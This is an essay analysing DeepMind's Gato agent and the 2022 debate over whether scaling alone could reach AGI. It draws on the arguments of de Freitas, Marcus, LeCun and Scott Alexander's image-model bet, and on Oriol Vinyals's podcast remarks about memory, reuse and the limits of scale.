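# Oriol Vinyals on Gato and whether scale is enough for AGI

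## What Gato was and what its experiments showed about scale

Gato is a neural network that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented on 12 May 2022. With a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), it could play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna, Parisotto and colleagues (2022) trained it on 604 tasks. They use "generalist agent" to mean a single network that acts in many different environments. The paper set off an argument about whether human-level AI now required anything more than a bigger network of the same kind.

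Two of Gato's twenty authors differed on whether scale is enough for AGI. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind who had overseen the project, wrote the tweet that gave The Independent its headline, *‘The Game is Over’*. Oriol Vinyals, whom the Lex Fridman Podcast introduced that summer as DeepMind's deep learning lead, had advised on the project. He thought Gato was a beginning and that scale might not be enough.

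The dispute was over whether scale is enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term in 2001, unaware that Gubrud had already used it. Definitions still differ, so two people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it was AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A 2023 definition by Suleyman and Bhaskar, one of many included in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires a machine that beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

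### Three claims about scale

Scaling means training with more parameters (weights), more data and more computing power while keeping the basic method. Its best-known defence is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers who want results within one project tend to build in what people already know about the problem, which helps for a while, but general methods overtake this approach once much more computation becomes available. Reed and colleagues cite Sutton for this pattern in their introduction.

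The argument over Gato mixed together three claims. The first is that scale helps, meaning that bigger networks do better on the same tasks. The second, the necessity claim, is that nobody will reach AGI without scaling, whatever else it takes. The third, the sufficiency claim, is that scaling existing methods will produce AGI without fundamentally new ideas, and its slogan is "scale is all you need". A person can accept necessity and reject sufficiency, just as reaching orbit takes a great deal of fuel but also takes a rocket. Sutton's lesson is about which kind of method wins in the long run. It leaves open whether anyone has found the right method yet, though it is easy to read a stronger claim into it.

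These claims also require different evidence. Comparing a small network with a large one can show that scale helps. To argue that scale is necessary, one needs some reason to think that small systems can't reach AGI. The claim that scale is sufficient is a prediction about performance at scales larger than anyone has measured.

### How Gato turns everything into one sequence

Gato is a transformer, the network design behind modern language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. In a language model, tokens are words or pieces of words. Reed and colleagues converted every other kind of data into tokens too.

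Standard software splits text into word pieces from a list of 32,000 and gives each an integer. Atari button presses are already integers. Joint torques and other continuous values need more processing. If a value lies outside the range from −1 to 1, a logarithmic formula compresses it to fit. The software then sorts the value into one of 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to the bin number, so that these tokens come just after the text tokens. A torque of 0.25, for instance, falls into bin 640 and becomes token 32,640.

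Gato's software cuts each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small image-processing network turns each square into a list of numbers that the transformer can take in alongside the tokens. The squares never become integers from the vocabulary, and Gato never predicts them, so it can't produce images.

Consider a single step of an Atari game. The screen becomes 20 squares, in reading order. After them comes a separator, and then the slot for the action. In training, that slot holds the button that a recorded player pressed at that moment, say "left". The network gives a probability to every token that could come next, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "left". If it gave 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61; if it gave 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to bring the penalty down. Over a whole batch of sequences the quantity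 to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{b}\sum_{l} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\big(s_l^{(b)} \mid s_1^{(b)},\dots,s_{l-1}^{(b)}\big)$$

where *s* with index *l* is the item at position *l* of sequence *b*, and θ stands for the weights. The mask *m* equals 1 for text and for recorded actions, and 0 for everything else, so the 20 squares inform the prediction without adding to the penalty.

When Gato plays for itself, its own choice of button replaces the recorded one. DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes a loop in which Gato picks an action one token at a time, the environment carries it out and returns a new observation, and the observation is added to the end of the sequence. Many tasks look alike at the start, so the sequence usually opens with part of a successful demonstration to show which task is wanted. All of this has to fit in the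 context window, the recent tokens a model can take into account at once. Gato's window holds 1,024 tokens, and each Atari step uses 22, so it covers about 46 steps, or a few seconds of play at most.

Gato was trained by imitation learning, which means it learned to reproduce recorded behaviour. Most of the recordings came from specialist agents that had learned one environment, or one family of environments, by reinforcement learning. The training formula did not include the game score, which mattered only indirectly, because for some environments the team kept only episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's return. Of the 604 tasks, 596 were control tasks, and they made up about 85% of the training mixture. The other eight were datasets of text, or of images with text.

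### What the experiments found

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and scored its average performance on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the expert's score for that task. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks. The paper counts these out of all 604 tasks, although the eight text and image datasets have no such expert score. The share is about three quarters with or without those eight.

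How impressive that is depends on the expert. DeepMind Lab, a simulator of 3D mazes and puzzles, supplies 254 of the tasks. The "expert" there was one agent that the team had trained on 18 levels and then ran on all the others with no further training, so half its score on a given level may not amount to competent play. Atari results are easier to judge because human scores exist. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44. Reed and colleagues took the gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, which is plausible because 1.2 billion parameters may be too few to hold hundreds of tasks without interference between them. But the gap could also exist because the other network spent all its training on Atari, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Gato was weak in conversation, and in one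 sample dialogue it named Marseille as the capital of France.

The team tested scale directly by comparing networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. They scored each network as a percentage of expert performance, averaged the scores within each domain and then across domains, and plotted the result over the course of training. For the same number of training tokens, bigger networks did clearly better, which is good evidence that scale helps.

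It is much weaker evidence for anything beyond that. Three model sizes spanning a factor of fifteen can show a trend without showing where it bends. Only the number of parameters varied, so the experiment doesn't show what more data or a wider range of tasks would have done. I think the choice of metric is a more serious limitation than the number of points. The scores measure performance on tasks from the training set, relative to the agents that Gato was imitating. Even if the curve were extended indefinitely, it would lead to a network that does several hundred familiar tasks about as well as the specialists did.

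Gato has about 1.2 billion parameters because it had to control a robot arm in real time. The arm needed a new command 20 times a second, which left Gato 50 milliseconds to process the camera images and generate every component of the action, one token after another. A larger network takes longer per token, so Reed and colleagues chose the largest size that could keep up on their hardware. They expected faster hardware to allow larger models. The team could have trained a far larger model without this constraint. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, has 175 billion parameters, about 150 times as many as Gato. Gato's size is therefore not evidence about whether returns to scale were running out.

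AGI would also have to handle tasks it had not been trained on, so the team tested Gato for transfer, which is improvement on one task that comes from training on others. They kept four tasks out of the main training run (pre-training) for this purpose. Ideally Gato would have learned each new task from demonstrations in its context window, but the demonstrations were too long to fit, a weakness that Vinyals later singled out. The team instead used fine-tuning, a short further round of training, on a limited number of demonstrations. They compared four starting points: a network pre-trained on all the data, one pre-trained only on data from the new task's domain, one pre-trained only on text and images, and one with no pre-training.

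The results were mixed. On balancing a pole on a cart, and on an assembly task for a simulated robot arm, pre-training on all the data worked best, and pre-training only on data from the same domain came second. Pre-training only on text and images did not help with the pole and hurt performance on the assembly task. On a DeepMind Lab task about collecting apples, pre-training on other DeepMind Lab levels was enough to approach the maximum score, so adding the other data gave no further benefit. Text and images alone did help on this task, perhaps because the simulator's scenes look fairly natural. On the Atari game *Boxing*, the network with no pre-training beat all the others. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game looks too different from the rest of the data for pre-training to transfer.

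The team's best result came from the real robot. Every stacking demonstration in the pre-training data showed a red object going onto a blue one. The team recorded 500 new demonstrations of blue onto green, less than three hours of data, and fine-tuned Gato on them with some simulated examples mixed in. Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network that learned from the new demonstrations alone succeeded once in 200 attempts.

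### Whether Gato only copies specialists

*Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, called Gato a "subhuman AGI" and a small version of models soon to come. A machine-learning practitioner replied that Gato was hardly more of an agent than a cloud drive holding all the specialist models, plus a script to choose which one to run. The practitioner argued that training a Gato requires training the specialists first, so one might as well fine-tune the nearest specialist for a new task.

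Oliver Sourbut (2022), in *Gato's generalisation*, developed the objection in more detail, though he admitted to playing devil's advocate. He considered Gato no more general than the collection of experts behind it, which would make it a case of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of others. (MIT Technology Review's short biography *Oriol Vinyals* lists distillation among Vinyals's contributions.) Nor was Gato a compact substitute for the experts. DeepMind's original Atari-playing networks of 2013 learned without demonstrations, one network per game, and each had under a million parameters, roughly a thousandth of Gato's count. Sourbut read the fine-tuning tests as showing that closely related pre-training speeds up learning, while unrelated pre-training does little or hinders it. Four held-out tasks, only one of them from Atari, seemed to him too few to support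 a claim of generality.

Reed and colleagues instead set out to test whether one agent could become capable at many tasks and then adapt to others with little extra data, which would spare researchers from designing a new system for each. They also hypothesised that scaling data, computation and parameters could extend such an agent towards any task of interest, which comes close to saying that scale is enough. Another commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that recordings can come from people, programs too slow to use in practice, or agents that have since been deleted, so a collection of specialist models is not always available as an alternative.

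The sceptics were right about most of what Gato could do in 2022. The blue-on-green test seems to be the best evidence against the objection, but it compares Gato with a network that had no pre-training. It therefore shows that pre-training is valuable, but not that pre-training on hundreds of unrelated tasks is more valuable than pre-training on robot data. The paper's appendix suggests the opposite. When the team varied the pre-training data for simulated stacking, the network pre-trained only on the stacking domain adapted best overall.

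Gato's experiments did not settle whether larger successors would show more transfer between distant tasks. One participant in the LessWrong exchange expected this transfer to appear once models grew and trained on more tasks. The practitioner agreed that it might, but thought the same resources would achieve more on a narrower, more relevant set of tasks. When fine-tuned on simulated stacking, larger versions of Gato generally needed fewer demonstrations to adapt, which gives the optimists some support. But the tests that could separate distant transfer from transfer between similar tasks, those that varied the pre-training data, all used the 364-million-parameter network. Nobody repeated them at a second size to see whether the benefit of unrelated data grew.

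## De Freitas's claim that the game was over, and the replies

The argument began on 13 May 2022, the day after DeepMind presented Gato, with Tristan Greene's article in The Next Web, *DeepMind’s astounding new ‘Gato’ AI* (2022). Greene wrote that AGI now seemed unlikely to arrive "in our lifetimes". He compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, not to a single game that people can play in 600 ways. Greene thought neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had solved the first problem on the way to AGI, which was to build an AI that learns new things without training.

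Taken literally, that test would rule out people, who also need practice. It makes more sense if it requires a system to learn a new task from instructions or a few examples, with no further change to its weights. Gato's developers had wanted this too, but their demonstrations didn't fit in the context window. GPT-3 could already do this in small ways, such as using an unfamiliar word in a sentence, so Greene's verdict on OpenAI was too harsh.

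De Freitas answered on Twitter the next day, in a thread that The Next Web reprinted. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote. He said models still had to become bigger, safer, more efficient, faster at producing output and better at remembering, and that they needed more kinds of data, including "INNOVATIVE DATA". He wrote that solving "these scaling challenges" would deliver AGI and that philosophy about symbols would not help. He added that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was right, and so was Rich Sutton, though he considered Sutton's "bitter lesson" sweet.

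The thread gave no date for AGI, but the press soon implied that it was close. The Independent claimed in a headline that DeepMind had announced it was on the verge of human-level AI, and Slashdot's *DeepMind Unveils 'Gato' AI* had repeated the story by 17 May. DeepMind had made no such announcement. The same story reported that when the researcher Alex Dimakis asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a judge can't tell the machine from a person, de Freitas replied "Far still." He also called safety "probably the biggest challenge we face", which seems at odds with his claim that the game was over.

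Futurism's *Ay Gee Eye* took de Freitas's remark about Sutskever as support for Sutskever's suggestion that some neural networks might be slightly conscious, although the thread never mentioned consciousness. A guest article in VentureBeat said de Freitas believed Gato was effectively a demonstration of AGI, which he hadn't written either. In MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind’s new AI model misses what’s actually cool*, Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, who had worked on Gato with de Freitas, declined to say whether it was heading towards AGI, and Kay likened such forecasts to predicting the stock market.

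### What the thread claimed

On its own, the opening tweet claims that scale is enough. The list makes that claim less clear, because several items are research problems that a bigger training run would not solve. Some of them match Gato's limits. Faster output would have allowed a larger Gato, and better memory would have helped with its short context window. For memory, de Freitas recommended research on S4, a 2021 network design that handles very long sequences without the attention mechanism that transformers rely on. Someone who thought larger transformers were enough would have little reason to recommend an alternative to them.

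Part of this work, the research on efficiency and stability, does belong under scaling. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, points out that a large training run also needs a stable training procedure, which many optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights) can't provide. On this account, the field could scale only once it had Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each weight. New forms of memory and new kinds of data fit the word less well, since they change what a network can learn from as well as how much.

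So de Freitas's claim in the thread is broader than his slogan. He was saying that ordinary deep-learning research, on problems that people in the field could already name in 2022, would be enough for AGI. This is more plausible than the claim that size is enough, but it is also harder to test. If AGI turned out to need a new kind of memory, de Freitas could count that as a scaling challenge that somebody had solved, while a critic could count it as the fundamentally new idea that scaling had lacked.

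Citing Sutton doesn't establish that scale is enough, since the Bitter Lesson concerns only which methods win. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* treats "scale is all you need" as a separate, much stronger reading that few language researchers seem seriously committed to.

De Freitas did rule out one thing in the thread, the "philosophy about symbols". Symbolic AI represents knowledge explicitly and applies rules to it. As in algebra, a rule for "x is on top of y" works for any x and y. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had campaigned for years to combine symbolic AI with neural networks. De Freitas thought that symbols were tools in the world, which large networks could easily create and use. A person doing long division on paper uses symbols in this sense, whether or not their brain contains anything like them.

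### Marcus's reply

Marcus replied almost at once in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. "Alt Intelligence" was his term for using huge amounts of data, often records of human behaviour, as a substitute for intelligence. He called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles", then conceded that the name was "not entirely fair", since de Freitas knew that making models bigger was not enough by itself. He objected that, except perhaps for "smarter memory", nothing on de Freitas's list came from psychology, linguistics or philosophy. Both men thought that work remained, but they disagreed about which fields the ideas would come from.

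Marcus's main evidence was a set of mistakes. DALL-E 2, the image generator OpenAI had released that spring, had trouble with the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube". *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022), by Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, had found similar trouble with other prompts that require compositionality, the ability to work out how the parts of a description fit together. *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022), by Conwell and Ullman, then found a large gap between DALL-E 2's pictures and what people accept as a reasonable depiction of very simple relations. De Freitas had said that big networks have no trouble with symbols, and on this evidence he was wrong about the networks of 2022.

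Marcus had less support for his suggestion that the mistakes might call for a "fundamental rethink" of AI. He himself noted that a predecessor of DALL-E 2 did better on the cubes. That points to a fault in DALL-E 2's design, which engineers might fix without a fundamental rethink.

Marcus argued that all neural networks made these mistakes, which would make the mistakes matter more. He wrote that the failures had not changed since Jerry Fodor and Steven Pinker described them in separate articles in 1988. Fodor's article, written with Zenon Pylyshyn, was about systematicity, such as the fact that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A symbolic system should handle both sentences because they use the same parts and the same rule. A neural network could in principle learn one without the other, so if it handles both, that needs an explanation.

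Researchers still disagree about whether networks have met this challenge. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni argued that a network could match human systematicity if it were trained on many small tasks designed to teach it to recombine familiar parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested Lake and Baroni's model and found that it struggled with rules even slightly outside its training data. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) also reports a gap between networks and people, but says that it is smaller than ever and that people are imperfect at this kind of generalisation too.

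Marcus was therefore right that the problem was old and unsolved, but he treated a shrinking gap as fixed when he wrote "have not changed". Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about how to explain the human mind, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) recounts that they accepted that a neural network might implement a symbolic system. Even if they were right about everything, a large network could still reach AGI by learning to behave like a symbolic system.

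Marcus's point about induction is stronger. He thought Sutton was "almost correct" about the past but unjustified in projecting it forward, since success on some problems doesn't guarantee success on the rest. He also argued that Sutton had undersold the alternative, because nearly all the world's software still runs on knowledge that people put there by hand. He cited Flash Fill, a spreadsheet feature that uses classical programming to learn a pattern from a single example. Henney (2022) made a similar case from organisations in *Scaling False Peaks*, arguing that a small business can run on spreadsheets but no company reaches the size of Amazon by making its spreadsheets bigger.

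Later in 2022 Marcus suggested that the trend could end because data or computing power might run out, or because some important tasks might not improve with size. On one test of implied meaning (someone who says "I wore gloves" when asked whether they left fingerprints means no), the best model scored 80.6%, and for most models size made little difference. Marcus presented these limits only as possibilities, but they are enough to show that a rising curve can't prove that scale is sufficient, which is a fair objection to De Freitas's claim that the game was over. But the argument from 1988 is an induction too. It projects a long record of failure forward, so it deserves the same caution.

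The essay ends with the much bolder claim that researchers will have to learn from how people reason and acquire language to build AGI, and that it is "sheer hubris" to believe otherwise. Marcus cites the Wright brothers, who learned something about control from birds without copying them. He may be right, but his other arguments don't establish this. If scaling fails, the missing idea could come from mathematics or tinkering as easily as from psychology. Marcus also grants that the programs that beat champions at chess and Go owed little to human intelligence, and that it is reasonable to try several approaches while nobody knows how to build a flexible mind. It is hard to believe that and also be sure that one approach is indispensable.

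De Freitas never replied, according to Marcus's later post. By January 2025 he was a vice president at Microsoft AI. In the company's profile of him, *Nando de Freitas* (2025), he talked about his career and his hopes for AI but did not return to the claim.

### Doubts from within deep learning

Unlike Marcus, an outside critic of deep learning, Yann LeCun had helped to found the field. On 17 May LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted numbered remarks, which Choe (2022) quotes at length in *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*. He wrote that scaling was "necessary but not sufficient" because the field still lacked some fundamental concepts. (He spoke of human-level AI and rejected the term AGI, arguing that even humans are specialised.) He said machines had to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do. They also had to predict the effects of their own actions, cope with a world that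 isn't fully predictable, and plan by breaking a task into smaller ones. He thought some of the new concepts might be "around the corner", but nobody knew how many were needed, so nobody could say how long human-level AI would take.

LeCun wanted all of this to work with gradient-based learning, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that produced Gato. He thus rejected the claim that scale was sufficient without accepting Marcus's case for symbols. It is less clear how far he disagreed with de Freitas. LeCun might see a machine that learns from video and plans over long periods as a new concept, while de Freitas might see it as a matter of more modalities and smarter memory. They clearly differed in confidence, since LeCun thought nobody yet knew how to overcome the obstacles. But in his post he listed the missing abilities without arguing that larger networks couldn't acquire them. Language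 Log's *AMI not AGI?* records that he had not softened his view by May 2025, when he said that just scaling up language models would never lead to human-level AI.

Murray Shanahan, a senior scientist at DeepMind, also had doubts. The Decoder's *Deepmind* quotes him as writing, "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe." He saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would bring human-level generalisation, and he was glad that the company was working in several directions. His point about the evidence holds whether or not scale turns out to be enough, and given Gato's mixed results on transfer, it is the easiest position in the exchange to defend. Vinyals would also stop short of saying that summer that scale was enough.

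Jacob Andreas of MIT told MIT Technology Review that bigger models would still lack "lifelong learning", the ability to be taught something once and then use it in every later decision. Gato's weights stayed fixed after training, so it lost whatever dropped out of its context window, and a larger network with the same design would have lost it too.

### Alexander's bet

Scott Alexander disputed Marcus's use of models' mistakes as evidence. In *My Bet*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in June 2022, he gave a recent version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed when Marcus tried them in 2020. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking was. He also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had patched Marcus's examples, and found no sign that it had. He gave the newer version 4.5 points on six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He expected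 DALL-E's errors to disappear in newer models too.

Marcus answered that the scores had improved but the underlying problem, the lack of any model of the world, had not. He offered to bet that he would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander turned this down because he expected the same thing. In a further post on Astral Codex Ten, he argued that such failures can't show which side is right, because both sides would predict them. If scale is what matters, small networks ought to reason badly, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 were both probably far smaller than the brain. GPT-3, which had roughly a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, reasoned better.

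Alexander, though a critic of Marcus, was not certain that scale would suffice. He put himself "close to 50-50" on whether larger networks would develop a proper model of the world. He gave a 40% chance to a scenario close to the claim that scale is enough, in which AGI would arrive with no further paradigm shift, only basic additions such as sensors and longer context windows.

Alexander did bet $100 with a commenter called Vitor, who thought that DALL-E's confusions went to "the very heart of the issue". They agreed to test the best image generator available on 1 June 2025 on five prompts, with ten tries at each. One prompt was for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, and another was for a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail.

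He declared victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, on the strength of pictures from Google's Imagen. Evaluators at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, disagreed and allowed him one prompt out of five. Forecasters were hasty too. The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) stood at 90%, and the answer was no. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the full record:

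| Date | Image generator | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

Gwern, the writer whom the two had named as referee, agreed in 2025 that Alexander had won.

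The result counts against Vitor's view, and against any argument that treats the errors of 2022 as a barrier that neural networks can't pass. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality, since the prompts had been public for three years and it still made mistakes on new ones. But training on the published prompts can't fully explain the result, because Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o also drew a scene he had made up, in which a red basketball sits on a blue frisbee that a scientist is holding in a nightclub.

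The terms were generous. One good picture in ten is enough for an illustrator who can choose the best, as Marcus, Davis and Aaronson had remarked of DALL-E 2, but not where safety depends on the answer. GPT-4o got all five prompts right at the first attempt, so the leniency made no difference. It failed a longer prompt that Alexander wrote to celebrate, with a fox, a raven, a basketball and a newspaper. Crowded scenes remained difficult for a while. *SANEval* (2026), a test of image generators published in February, still reports trouble with spatial relations and with giving several objects the right attributes. Two months later, Simon Willison (2026) shared a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle.

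Even a perfect score wouldn't refute Marcus's deeper claim, as Alexander had admitted in 2022. Someone could keep upgrading ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, to deal with each new complaint, and it still wouldn't understand anything.

The bet is also poor evidence about the effect of size. Alexander had predicted that a model much bigger than DALL-E 2 but "otherwise basically no different" would fix the errors. GPT-4o, the model that won the bet, was a different kind of system. DALL-E 2 turned the prompt into a compressed summary and generated the picture from that, whereas in GPT-4o the model that reads the prompt also generates the picture. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from the redesign. The outcome fits de Freitas's list, which includes better data and more modalities, much better than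 it fits his slogan.

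## What Vinyals said about Gato and scale in 2022

"Gato is not the end, it's the beginning," Vinyals wrote on Twitter, followed by "Meow" and a cat emoji (*gato* is Spanish for "cat"). The wording comes from Lex Fridman, who read the tweet to him in a Lex Fridman Podcast episode released on 26 July 2022. Fridman gave no date for the tweet, so Vinyals may have posted it before de Freitas's "The Game is Over!", though it sounds like an answer to it. Vinyals told Fridman that he had put thought into the tweet and was probably just explaining where the field was going. He named neither de Freitas nor Marcus in the interview and doesn't appear to have answered either of them directly in public, though a tweet would be easy to miss.

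The conversation lasted more than two hours, so Vinyals could explain himself far more fully than in a tweet, but software produced the transcripts, and they contain errors. His name appears as "Aurel Vinales" in one and "Oriel Veniales" in another. In the first, he says that current training methods "would clearly like" certain abilities; the second has "lack", which makes more sense. Vinyals was also speaking from memory. He told Fridman that Gato gives images their own range of integers, alongside those for text and actions, but in *A Generalist Agent* the image squares never become integers. The interview is therefore better evidence of what he believed than of how Gato worked, and a single word such as "possibly" deserves less weight than it would in print.

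### Why Gato was only a beginning

Gato had about a billion parameters at a time when, Vinyals told Fridman, 100 billion was common and some models were approaching trillions. It was also worse at its tasks than the specialist agents it had learned from. He hoped that in a larger version, learning from internet text would help with playing Atari games, and vice versa, but he conceded that the team had not quite seen this happen.

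The machine-learning practitioner who criticised Gato on LessWrong was harsher, calling the paper's transfer results "mostly or entirely negative" in a comment on *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI*. That goes too far, since pre-training on all the data helped with two of the four held-out tasks. But the practitioner was nearly right about the link Vinyals had in mind. *Boxing* was the only Atari game among the held-out tasks, and the network with no pre-training played it best.

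Vinyals had an idea of why the link was missing. Inside Gato, the word "cat" and a picture of a cat start out as unrelated lists of numbers. They become similar only if the training data connects them, as a captioned photograph does. Few recordings of Atari games come with such descriptions. He suggested telling the model in words that it was about to play an Atari game. Gato's prompts contained no such explanation. According to *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a summary of the research from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a quarter of the training sequences for simulated tasks opened with a prompt made up of observations and actions from the same task. Half of these prompts came from a random point in the recording, and the rest came from its end, which also showed the model the goal.

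He also suggested writing the actions as words. In Gato, "up" in an Atari game is a number, and the model has to learn what that number does. If the action were the words "up in Atari", the model could use everything it had learned about "up" from text. He expected better results to come "not only through scale, but also through some new research".

Up to this point, Vinyals and de Freitas mostly agreed. De Freitas had also asked for innovative data, and could have counted both of Vinyals's suggestions among his scaling challenges. They differed more in how sure they were of the outcome. De Freitas had written that solving those challenges would deliver AGI, while Vinyals said only that the synergy might emerge.

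### Memory, learning and starting again

Before the conversation reached Gato, Fridman asked whether an AI could ever replace him as an interviewer. In response, Vinyals listed things that models couldn't yet do. They learned as "passive observers" of recorded data, and their weights stopped changing after deployment. This was true of both language models and AlphaGo and AlphaStar, DeepMind's programs for Go and the strategy game StarCraft II. Jacob Andreas had made much the same complaint about Gato that spring.

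A deployed model's working memory was its context window, which Vinyals said held about 2,000 words. A user's name could be available to the model for a while and then be lost. His own conversation with Fridman was perhaps ten times too long to fit. He thought this limit was the main flaw of transformers, and said the field lacked both the technology for a memory that builds up over a lifetime and the benchmarks to measure one. Researchers had tried adding hierarchies of memory, which keep a compressed version of older material, but they kept returning to the standard design.

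Lastly, developers trained each new model from scratch. Vinyals said he would have complained about this ten years earlier. Evolution builds on what came before, whereas a laboratory discards its old weights every few months and starts again from random ones. He used his strongest language here, saying that "something is missing fundamentally" and that it wasn't clear what the solution would look like.

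These gaps are not equally strong evidence against the claim that scale is enough. Retraining from scratch is wasteful, but a company with enough computing power can do it anyway, and Vinyals agreed that Gato would not be hard to enlarge if it were retrained. So the gap he called fundamental is mostly a matter of cost. Memory is a harder case because a standard transformer compares each token with all the tokens before it, so a window ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. More computing power can extend the window somewhat, and a better design might extend it further with less computation.

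The lack of learning after deployment is the most serious of the three, because making a network larger doesn't let it update its weights. However, a model with a long enough context window could keep what it had been taught there and might not need to update them. Vinyals asked whether models should change their weights as people teach them, but didn't answer.

### Flamingo and the case for reuse

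Vinyals's example of a way to avoid retraining was Flamingo, which DeepMind had released a few weeks before Gato. As he described it, the team started with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and froze its weights so that further training could not change them. They attached a smaller network already trained to process images, and inserted new components into Chinchilla that adjusted its internal calculations when the input included a picture. Then they trained the new parts on data that combined pictures with text. The additions had about 10 billion parameters, so the unchanged Chinchilla model made up about seven-eighths of the finished network.

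Flamingo could then hold a conversation about a picture and pick up a new visual task from a few examples. If a user showed it pictures of sums with their answers, it would start to do the arithmetic in new pictures. Vinyals credited this to the knowledge of language that Chinchilla already had. He also mentioned a photograph in which Barack Obama secretly adds to the weight of a man standing on a scale. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, had once used it as an example of a joke that no computer vision system could understand. Users could now discuss it with Flamingo, though Vinyals called this anecdotal and "not a proof".

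Flamingo thus seems to have had some of the synergy that Gato lacked, since what it had learned from text helped it with images. It's hard to say why. Scale could be the reason, since Flamingo was nearly 70 times the size of Gato. But Flamingo also reused a strong language model and trained on data in which words and pictures already belonged together, so better methods could also explain it.

Vinyals said reuse let the Flamingo team work with a large network without training one again, so reuse is also not an alternative to scale. He compared it to software engineering, where programmers build on existing libraries and rarely rewrite them. He called this approach modularity, thought it was "here to stay", and gave it as another reason for calling Gato a beginning.

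But he didn't think Flamingo had solved the problem. When Fridman imagined joining hundreds of networks together, including one for weather patterns and one for StarCraft, Vinyals called the idea beautiful, then asked whether DeepMind's next language model would build on Chinchilla or discard it. Flamingo had shown how to give a trained network a new sense, but not how to turn it into a larger and better version of itself.

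### "Necessary" but "possibly not sufficient"

Late in the interview, Fridman read out the main conclusion of Sutton's Bitter Lesson and asked whether it was right. Vinyals agreed with much of it. He liked the idea of giving a network raw data and letting it learn the rest, though his suggestion that someone should label Gato's games in words doesn't quite fit with this. He said scaling up felt "at the very least" necessary for building very complex systems, but "possibly not sufficient, barring that we need a couple of breakthroughs".

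The end of that sentence doesn't quite make sense. He most likely meant that scale may fall short because the field may also need a couple of breakthroughs. This fits his remark elsewhere in the interview that "maybe transformers are not enough". A moment later he said that he was certainly convinced scale would be needed. So he was confident that scale was necessary and doubted that it was sufficient, but didn't rule it out. LeCun, by contrast, had said that scaling was not sufficient and that nobody knew how many new concepts were missing. The phrase "a couple" suggests that Vinyals expected the number to be small, if he meant it literally.

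Vinyals gave better reasons for doubting that scale is enough than for believing that it is necessary. He cited the gaps in memory and learning, and said that nobody had yet found a universal recipe that would work on any new problem without extra effort. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used the same general approach as other deep learning, but its developers still had to find techniques specific to proteins. His only argument that scale is necessary was the success of large models so far, which shows that scale has worked well but doesn't show that nothing else could.

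De Freitas had written that Ilya Sutskever, a friend and former collaborator of Vinyals, was right. Vinyals recalled a well-known talk in which Sutskever, presenting a paper they had written together, said that a large neural network and enough labelled data would solve basically all problems. Vinyals had heard an even more controversial version when they rehearsed the talk in a hotel room. He admired Sutskever's "deep belief" in scaling and said scaling might turn out to be the right path, with a bit of luck involved.

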